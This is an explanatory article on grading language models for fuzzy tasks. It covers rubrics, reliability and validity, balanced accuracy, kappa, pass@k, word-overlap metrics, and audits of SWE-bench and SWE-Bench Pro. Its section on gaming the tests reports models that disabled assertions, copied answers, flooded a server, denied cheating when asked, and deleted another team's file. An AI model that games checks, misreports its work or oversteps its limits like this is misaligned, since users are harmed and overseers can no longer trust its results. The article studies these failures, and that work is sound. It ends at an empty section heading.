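# Objective metrics and rubric-based model judges for evaluating language models on fuzzy tasks

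## What makes a task fuzzy, and what it means to grade one

Evaluating a language model, a program trained to produce text, means giving it tasks and scoring its outputs. Developers use the scores to compare models, to decide whether a model is fit for release and, increasingly, to train the next one. Some outputs are simple to score because a program can check them, for example by testing whether code compiles or whether an arithmetic answer matches the key. But much of what people want from language models, such as medical advice, research reports and changes to large pieces of software, can be good in one respect and poor in another, and nobody has a program that reliably tells the good outputs from the bad. Developers now mostly have another language model, a *model judge*, grade these outputs against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

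A *grader* is the program, person or model that assigns the score. The *ground truth* is the correct verdict, which is used to check the grader. It can differ from the label in a dataset. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how model judges handle scientific claims that go further than their evidence. They treat the correct verdict as a fact about the claim and its evidence, regardless of what any annotator thinks. But they still need annotators to identify that verdict, and when the annotators are wrong, a grader that agrees with them is wrong too.

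An *objective metric* is a score computed by a fixed procedure, so everyone gets the same result on the same output. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a spam filter. Once people agree on the labels and the metric, any two evaluators will calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions. An objective metric can still give wrong results, because the labels may contain mistakes or the procedure may test the wrong thing. For example, a program that looks for an exact match with "Madison" will always reject the correct answer "The capital is Madison".

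### Fuzzy tasks

A *fuzzy task* is one that is hard to evaluate. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says this can happen because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether a clear goal has been met. A request to make a settings page "nicer" has an unclear goal, and two engineers could build quite different pages without either being wrong. A request to find the cause of a patient's fatigue has a clear goal, but a grader would need expertise, laboratory tests and probably some weeks of waiting. More checking can help grade the diagnosis, but it can't settle what "nicer" means for the settings page, which somebody has to decide.

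The post's author mainly objects that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) tend to leave out fuzzy tasks, which are awkward to grade but probably make up a large part of long software projects. The author argues that collections such as HCAST, a set of software tasks for measuring how long a piece of work AI systems can complete, may therefore overestimate what models can do on long work. The author also thinks that models do better when they can tell for themselves whether they have succeeded, which would inflate the estimate further, but describes this view as common lore with some support from results on verified tasks.

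The term "fuzzy" goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), which used it for tasks that no simple algorithmic or hand-coded training signal is adequate to teach a model. Cotra gave health advice as an example and contrasted it with the board game Go. Fuzziness is different from difficulty. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, plays better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not even recognise as good, but it could still be trained on a simple signal because the rules determine who won.

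Later writers made "fuzzy" one end of a spectrum. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published an essay titled "Crisp and fuzzy tasks" in November 2024. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute build on it in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, because they worry that flawed human judgement could produce misleading safety assessments. They call a task crisp if it has clear evaluation criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. They also define a stricter category, the *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, for which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

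The stricter category, "hard-to-supervise", is needed because their plain "fuzzy" includes some very easy cases. Hardly anyone can write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people easily recognise one. This task would barely be fuzzy by the definition in *Benchmarking Real Work*, since people can check the answer at a glance. That definition seems more useful for questions about grading, and it leaves "hard-to-supervise" for cases where asking people does not settle the matter. Bowkis and colleagues find such cases in the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, and polling more of them would only have confirmed the error. Leike's more recent essay, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although the team made them a research focus for a good part of 2025. Leike's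 example of something nobody yet knows how to evaluate reliably is research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing.

How fuzzy a task is depends on both the goal and the check, and there are many intermediate cases.

| Output | Is the goal clear? | How can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A function that must compile | Yes | A compiler settles it in seconds |
| A mathematical proof | Yes | A proof checker settles it if the proof is in a formal language; otherwise experts read it line by line |
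| A code change that a maintainer would accept | Partly: maintainers have standards they never wrote down | Tests cover the behaviour, and a maintainer has to read the rest |
| An answer to a medical question | Mostly | Physicians can look for errors and omissions, but usually nobody learns how the patient fared |
| A research proposal | Often not | Experts give opinions, and results arrive years later if at all |

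The function is at the crisp end largely because it only has to compile, and code can compile and still compute the wrong thing. If the function had to be easy for the next programmer to extend, the same code would belong near the middle of the table. Proofs are also less crisp than their position suggests. Bowkis and colleagues list them among the crisp tasks, yet also cite convincing but false proofs among the errors of current models, and a reader of ordinary mathematical prose has to catch these unaided. A medical answer usually contains some crisp parts, such as a maximum dose, within a judgement about what this particular person needed to hear.

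People can also move a task along the scale by preparing for the grading. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking a competition mathematics answer is trivial with an answer key, and that a good set of test cases lets the grader check code without reading it. For other tasks, preparation helps only somewhat. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check whether somebody has named one, but a name missing from the list still has to be looked up. Writing a rubric is an attempt at the same kind of preparation for tasks that have no answer key.

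A single scale hides differences between tasks that share a position on it. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects that "hard to verify" is no more a natural category than "birds that are not ravens". One reader of the post singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify and expects AI systems to automate those much sooner than the rest. This seems right for grading, because a grader with enough money can pay experts for a month of work but can't make them agree about what makes a research direction interesting.

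The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three domains according to the question an evaluator asks:

- In *number-go-up* domains the main question is whether some crisp quantitative metric improved. Much research on making AI systems more capable is like this.
- In *normal science* evaluators ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is correct. Carlsmith places physics, biology and neuroscience here, along with mathematics and logic, because their methods of evaluation are strong and well established.
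- In *conceptual research* neither experiments nor formal methods can carry most of the weight, and people have to rely on thinking about it. Philosophy and futurism are the typical cases, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching consensus there much weaker.

The sorting depends on the tools available for checking a piece of work, not on the kind of thinking that went into it. Relativity was a conceptual achievement, but it falls under normal science because observation and mathematics could test it. The division explains why "experts have to judge it" covers such different situations. A proposal to test a new drug and a proposal for a new theory of moral obligation may look equally fuzzy when a grader reads them, but the drug trial will eventually produce data that show whether the grader was right.

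The domains are less sharply divided than they look in the list. An experiment can give the same result every time and still measure something other than what the experimenters believe, and noticing this takes conceptual work. The same is true of graders, which can score consistently without measuring what their users think they measure.

### Programs, people and models as graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide for engineers, compares the three kinds of grader. Programs are fast and cheap, and they give the same result each time, but they are brittle because they reject valid answers that their designers did not foresee. The guide describes a flight-booking test that marked Claude Opus 4.5's attempt as a failure after the model found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had planned for.

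Human experts come closest to the judgement that users care about, and developers use them to check the other graders. But they are slow and expensive, so hiring enough of them to grade thousands of outputs is often impractical. Their verdicts are not ground truth either. Raschka notes that reviewers may interpret the same criterion differently, miss an error outside their field or prefer a familiar style of writing.

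Model judges fall between these two. They can grade free-form text and apply a rubric to far more outputs than a panel of physicians could read. But they cost more than a program, and the same judge may return different verdicts on the same output. Anthropic advises developers to calibrate them against human experts, so model judges reduce the need for human grading but don't remove it.

In practice, developers combine graders, using each for the part of the task it suits. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-service system handling a refund. A program checks the database to see whether the refund went through, another check limits the conversation to ten turns, and a model judge decides whether the replies showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Developers often combine graders for code changes too. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses only tests, but many developers add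 a rubric for code quality. Splitting the work this way makes the fuzzy part of the task smaller, but someone still has to decide how much a curt tone should lower the score when the refund is correct.

### Reliability and validity

The *reliability* of grading is how closely repeated or independent gradings agree, and its *validity* is how well the scores measure the intended quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from measurement theory, which social scientists developed to measure abstract things such as democracy, and connects them to two kinds of error. Random error harms reliability, as when a judge gives the same essay 7 today and 5 tomorrow. Systematic error harms validity by pushing scores in one direction, as when a judge always favours longer essays.

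Averaging reduces random error in grades but does not remove systematic bias. Averaging ten gradings of the same essay will even out scores that vary between 5 and 7, but if the judge favours length, the average will too. This also distinguishes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise from those on which experts' grades merely scatter, where a larger panel helps.

Chen and colleagues found that a model judge can give stable verdicts and still miss most of what it is supposed to detect. They compare such a grader, reliable but invalid, to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. They tested seven model judges on edited scientific claims from four domains. Some edits, such as reordering clauses, kept the meaning, and a good judge should ignore them. Others changed the claim's scope or certainty, for example by extending a result about one river basin to all basins, and a good judge should react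 to them. The researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that judges held steady on at least 90% of the harmless edits. At that setting, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The experiment covers only overclaiming in science, so the figures may not carry over to medical answers or code.

Validity is harder to establish than reliability because it can fail at more than one step. Measurement theorists distinguish the broad concept (say, good medical advice), the precise definition that researchers adopt, the scoring procedure, and the resulting scores. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting model judges, calls a measurement valid when one can meaningfully interpret the judge's scores in relation to the precise definition. A rubric that rewards accuracy and readability but omits when to seek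 emergency care fails at the scoring procedure, however carefully the judge applies it. This failure is called a lack of *content validity*. A measure has *predictive validity* if it forecasts something observable, such as whether patients act on the advice, and *convergent validity* if it correlates with another measure of the same thing.

Researchers have mostly defended model judges by showing that the judges' scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may not be valid themselves. Their example is the fluency criterion in SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries. The original annotators compared five summaries at once, rating them from 1 to 5 with a definition of fluency that concerned the quality of individual sentences. Of three papers that later tested model judges on this data, one wrote its own definition and used a scale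 from 1 to 3, another gave no definition, and the third kept the original wording but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Three papers and one criterion are too small a sample to show how common the problem is. Still, a correlation between ratings of three different things called fluency is weak evidence that any of them is the right one to measure.

Anthropic's guide recommends writing tasks on which two domain experts would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. This is a sensible way to make a test suite reliable, but it also excludes many fuzzy tasks by design, which is one cause of the sampling bias described in *Benchmarking Real Work*.

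### Measuring a grader's errors

If ground truth is available, a grader that marks each rubric criterion as met or unmet can be checked for two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an unmet criterion that the grader marks as met, and a *false negative* is a met criterion that it marks as unmet. In a medical rubric, a false positive might let an answer with a dangerous dose pass, while a false negative might penalise a sound answer for its wording.

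Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, combines the two kinds of error and can give a high score to a grader that never flags anything. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, gives an example from safety testing with 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a policy. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and wrongly flags 133 of the 917 clean responses. Judge B catches only 47 violations but wrongly flags just 69 clean responses. Plain accuracy is about 85% for A and 90% for B, but a judge that flagged nothing would score 91.7%.

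*Balanced accuracy* avoids this by scoring each class separately and averaging:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

For a rubric, sensitivity is the share of met criteria that the grader marks as met, and specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. In the safety example, the classes are violations and clean responses, and the score is the same whichever one is called positive. Judge A scores 0.81 and judge B 0.75, while the judge that flags nothing scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

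Collot and colleagues also show why this number matters for comparing models. If a model truly meets a share *x* of its criteria, a grader with sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f* will report

*y* = *s x* + *f* (1 − *x*)

so a true gap between two models shrinks by the factor *s* − *f*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2. It reports 62% for a model whose true rate is 60%, and 76% for a model whose true rate is 80%. A gap of 20 points has become 14. The ranking survives, but only on the assumption that the grader makes its errors at the same rates for both models. If it is more lenient towards one model's style, the formula no longer holds.

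In 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy found the one that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. The advantage may well be larger or smaller among real judges.

Often there is no ground truth, and all one has is two graders to compare. Raw agreement flatters them when most outputs pass. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

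kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each pass 90% of outputs and agree on 90% of them. If they passed outputs at random at that rate, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is low because the graders often disagree about which outputs fail. Out of 100 outputs, both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on 10, so of the ten outputs that one grader fails, the other fails only five. If each grader had passed half of the outputs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

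This dependence on the pass rate is one of two objections that Collot and colleagues raise against using kappa to choose a judge. When one class is rare, kappa can fall towards zero even for a grader that handles the rare class well, so a reported kappa means little without the pass rates. Their other objection is that kappa measures consistency between graders, and two graders who make the same mistakes agree perfectly. Balanced accuracy is the better measure where ground truth exists, but most fuzzy tasks have little of it, so kappa remains in use.

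## Scoring by compilers, tests and proof checkers

When a program does the grading, validity is harder to establish than reliability. Someone has to choose a property that the program can check, and that property may be close to what users want or very different from it.

### What each check establishes

Compilation is the weakest check in common use. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a machine. If it succeeds, the code follows the grammar of its language and, in many languages, doesn't use one kind of data where another is required, such as a date in place of a price. But a function that should sort a list will compile even if it returns the list unsorted.

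A unit test goes further than a compiler by running a piece of code on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. In *Research Update*, a 2025 study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, one task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting an emoji in half. The project's developers had written 26 test cases covering ten categories of input, including empty strings, negative positions and Chinese text. Code that passes all 26 very probably does the job, but it has only been shown to work in those cases. Benchmark designers usually hide the tests from the model, because a model that can see them may write code that handles only those cases.

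Exact matching suits questions with one short answer, such as a competition problem whose answer is a whole number. Designers usually convert equivalent forms first, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same. Exact matching checks the final answer but not the reasoning. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average.

IFEval, which researchers at Google released in 2023, uses simple programs to check whether free-form writing follows instructions. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions such as using no commas, writing at least 300 words or mentioning a keyword three times. A looser score also accepts an answer that passes once the program has removed formatting marks or the first or last line, so a comma in an opening line like "Sure, here is your essay" does not make an otherwise compliant answer fail. A pass shows only that the model followed the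 instruction, and an essay that gets every fact wrong can still pass. Because the programs check these narrow points reliably, researchers have also used IFEval and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench as answer keys for testing model judges.

Proof checkers give the strongest guarantee. In Lean, the best known of them, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Lean does not check whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The claim that *a* − *b* is never negative is false in ordinary arithmetic, but a careless translation of it into Lean has a valid proof. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem, because any conclusion follows from them. A person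 who understands both versions therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original, which can take a lot of judgement if the theorem rests on many definitions.

### Scoring several attempts

A language model can give different outputs to the same prompt, so a single attempt at each problem is a noisy measure. For code, developers often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes the tests. Making exactly *k* attempts and noting whether any of them passed would give a very rough estimate. OpenAI researchers therefore proposed in 2021 to make a larger number of attempts *n*, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate

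pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two of them pass. Pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4. Three of the ten possible pairs of attempts consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Calculating pass@2 from pass@1 as 1 − 0.6² gives 0.64. This method underestimates pass@2 on average because it includes cases in which the same failed attempt is picked twice. A benchmark's overall score is the average over its problems.

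A high pass@k is useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good tests can run five attempts and keep one that passes. But someone who asks for five research reports has to read them all and may still choose a bad one, so pass@1 is less misleading for fuzzy tasks.

### Counting words in common

Before model judges, researchers mostly scored translations and summaries by comparing their wording with a human-written text. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also appear in one or more reference translations, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output.

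An objective metric can rank a dangerous error above a correct summary. For example, if the reference summary of a clinical trial is "The drug did not reduce deaths", the summary "The drug did reduce deaths" contains five of the six words and gets a ROUGE-1 recall of 83%. "Mortality stayed level on this medicine" is correct but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

Counting longer phrases and adding more references both help somewhat. So does averaging over many texts, as BLEU's designers intended. But a system that consistently words things differently from the references will lose points no matter how many texts are averaged.

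### How SWE-bench grades code

Tests look much better than word counts for scoring code, since they run it instead of comparing its wording. The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench (2023). Each of its tasks pairs a real *issue*, which is a bug report or feature request, from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the *pull request* that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change that maintainers review before merging it into the main code.

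OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that come with each task:

- Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once somebody has fixed the issue.
- Others pass on the original code and should keep passing, which shows that the fix has not broken something else.

The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the task only if every test in both sets passes, so one unfair test makes a task practically unsolvable.

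The original SWE-bench had many unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as *SWE-bench Verified*. Developers of leading models then routinely reported their scores on this set. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to stop too.

### OpenAI's audits

By then the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher because nobody audited the other 362 problems. A model that solved every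 sound problem and none of the 82 would have scored about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the most that the benchmark could measure.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, was a request for diagrams to show type information. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", the name the original developer chose, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the task didn't describe. A pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests check all three, but the benchmark's description mentions only one.

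OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter that the description does not ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and exact fix for one task from its ID alone.

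The two problems make each other worse. If a test unfairly requires a particular function name, a capable model that has never seen the solution will fail, while a weaker one that has memorized the name may pass. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, because they had the extra information the tests required.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI had released it as a harder benchmark with the same design, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

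This time an automatic filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code investigated these further, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. The faults fall into four kinds, and some raise scores while others lower them.

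| Fault | What happens | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct code fails over a detail that the task never specified | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | A model that does what the prompt says fails the tests | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete code passes | Too high |

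The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Low coverage is probably the easiest of the four faults to overlook, because incomplete code that passes leaves no failure to investigate, unlike correct code that fails. The filter also screened all 731 tasks first, so the engineers could not catch faults in tasks it had not flagged.

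*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the full set, which estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. This is fairly close to OpenAI's two estimates, which fall to roughly 23% and 25% if we exclude the low-coverage tasks, which a model can solve too easily.

Others had also lost confidence in these benchmarks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ratings company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail with the hidden requirements in the tests, checks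 for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score seems especially useful because it would show how much the broken tasks had changed the ranking.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Most of the faults OpenAI's audits found make models look worse than they are. METR looked into the opposite error, where a code change passes every test but no maintainer would merge it, perhaps because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions.

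METR's 2025 study was a first attempt to measure this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, which had taken human developers 1.3 hours each on average. It passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

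In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written pull requests. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The code came from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers where each pull request had come from. They either accepted it or requested revisions, and gave their main reason if they requested revisions.

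METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written changes. The projects had already merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR reported each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the human rate. A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore scores 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. Together, these differences imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and produced something a maintainer would merge on about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment.

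The 68% acceptance rate for human changes shows how noisy expert judgement is, even on a question that experts answer every week. Many of the disagreements were about finishing touches. The maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and METR got similar results when it counted any change above 80% as a success. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Still, the gap would vanish only if the acceptance rate for human code were as low as 39%.

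METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- *Code quality* covers wordy code, bad style and disregard for the project's standards.
- *Breaking other code* means that the change fixed the issue but damaged something else in the project.
- *Core functionality* means that the change did not properly solve the issue, although it had passed the tests.

Some of the rejected code did not work, so the gap is not only a matter of taste. The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that had passed without solving the issue. They accepted only slightly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

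METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer normally revises the work after a reviewer comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the issues were old, the project's automatic checks were not running, and a maintainer might have recognised some of the human changes. If recognising them made maintainers more lenient towards human code, the true gap is smaller. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. Missing tests were the one fault that all four test-passing submissions shared in the 2025 study, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

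The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so we can't tell how much of this variation comes from the project and how much from the person. The evidence on trends is weaker still. Maintainers' acceptances rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available when they came out. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

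OpenAI found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct code. METR assumed that any change that failed the tests would also fail review, and when it checked 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, it found only one issue where the tests had rejected something a maintainer would accept. The sample was small and not random, which may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would fail at least one correct solution, while METR's maintainers reviewed the particular code that had failed, and code can fail an unfair test and still be bad enough for a maintainer to turn down.

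### Gaming the tests

A model may also pass the check without solving the task, which is an example of *reward hacking*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its own evaluations for such cases in late 2025. In one, o4-mini had to fix a bug that triggered an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if something is wrong. The model disabled the assertion, and the tests passed. CAISI found that o4-mini had similarly fitted its code to the tests on 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and found no cases of this for the other four models it checked. In a security test, GPT-4o was supposed to bring down a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped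 responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

CAISI treats looking up the answer as a different kind of cheating. GPT-5, for instance, found walkthroughs of hacking challenges online and copied the secret string that proves a challenge has been solved. The distinction matters for prevention because cutting off internet access stops a model from downloading the answer but not from disabling an assertion. Restoring the test files before grading already defeats models that try to edit them, as several did in CAISI's records.

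Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but later studies found much more. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges and audited each of the 1,518 records. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. The sternest instructions against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

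The newest cheating rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates.

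These figures do not measure how much cheating inflates a coding score, because Gray Swan also counts bad behaviour other than gaming tests. For example, Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The figures do suggest that comparing two models on the same tests can be badly misleading, since one may cheat many times as often as the other.

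Detecting the cheating also usually takes a person or a model judge. CAISI used a language model to search its records and had people confirm the model's findings. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a model read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. So even with an objective test, deciding which passes to believe often takes subjective judgment. Efroni avoids this by planting loopholes in the tasks and having a program reliably detect when models use them. This shows how often models exploit the planted loopholes, but it could miss their use of others.

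### The selection argument

The shortage of fuzzy tasks in benchmarks may make models look more capable than they are, even if every test is sound and no model cheats. The argument is that designers favour tasks that a program can score, and that models do worse on other tasks, partly because developers train them so heavily on scorable ones.

Designers clearly do select tasks in this way. METR did so openly in 2025, when it used only issues for which the original developers had written tests, and it warned that such issues may be unusually clear. Designers also make tasks crisper by specifying them in detail that few people would give when asking a colleague for a code change. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions specify which library to imitate, which version to match, what can be left out and that the result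 must be at least 5,000 times faster.

It is less clear whether models do worse on fuzzy work, and METR's studies are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Both studies applied two standards to the same tasks. A stricter standard lowers everybody's score, as the human code showed, so the relevant measure is how much more the models' scores drop than people's. The 24-point gap in the March study is an attempt to measure that difference. But all of those tasks came with tests, so the study cannot show how the models would do on work for which nobody could write tests.

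In the 2025 study, the issues averaged 1.3 hours and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them. That is not far from its success rate of roughly 50% on one-hour tasks in METR's main collection, which suggests that the core logic of the issues was not unusually hard. The problems were in the model's documentation, tests and formatting, which the automatic score did not measure.

The March study suggests how much the scoring method could affect forecasts. METR often describes a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by the automated tests and about 8 minutes when scored by the maintainers. METR considers the exact values unstable because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstated the horizon.

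FrontierCode 2.0 tries to cover some of what tests leave out. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, with criteria for whether they would merge the result. The prompts are deliberately informal. A prompt might mention a bug in one place, and the criteria might require the model to find and fix the same bug somewhere else. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This result doesn't clearly support the selection argument, because the tasks are large as well as fuzzy, and either property could explain the low score. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has some interest in showing that software engineering is far from solved.

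The most direct evidence against the argument would be that models do as well, relative to people, on fuzzy tasks as on crisp ones that take a person equally long. The argument would also be weaker if a short instruction to write tests and follow the project's conventions closed most of the gap. Benchmark scores would then still overestimate what a model does by default, but the missing skill would be small. If scores on both kinds of task rose at the same speed, benchmarks would remain a good guide to progress, but with a delay. METR's data on trends are too noisy to rule this out. METR also raises the possibility that documentation and tidy code will matter less once AI agents do most of the maintenance, though it thinks this somewhat unlikely.

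Overly strict tests lower scores, and a benchmark with enough of them could have an overall score that is too low. Checking this would require grading many fuzzy tasks, which takes a lot of time by hand. FrontierCode 2.0's developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, and much of what they produced was a list of criteria for others to apply.

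## How a model judge applies a rubric

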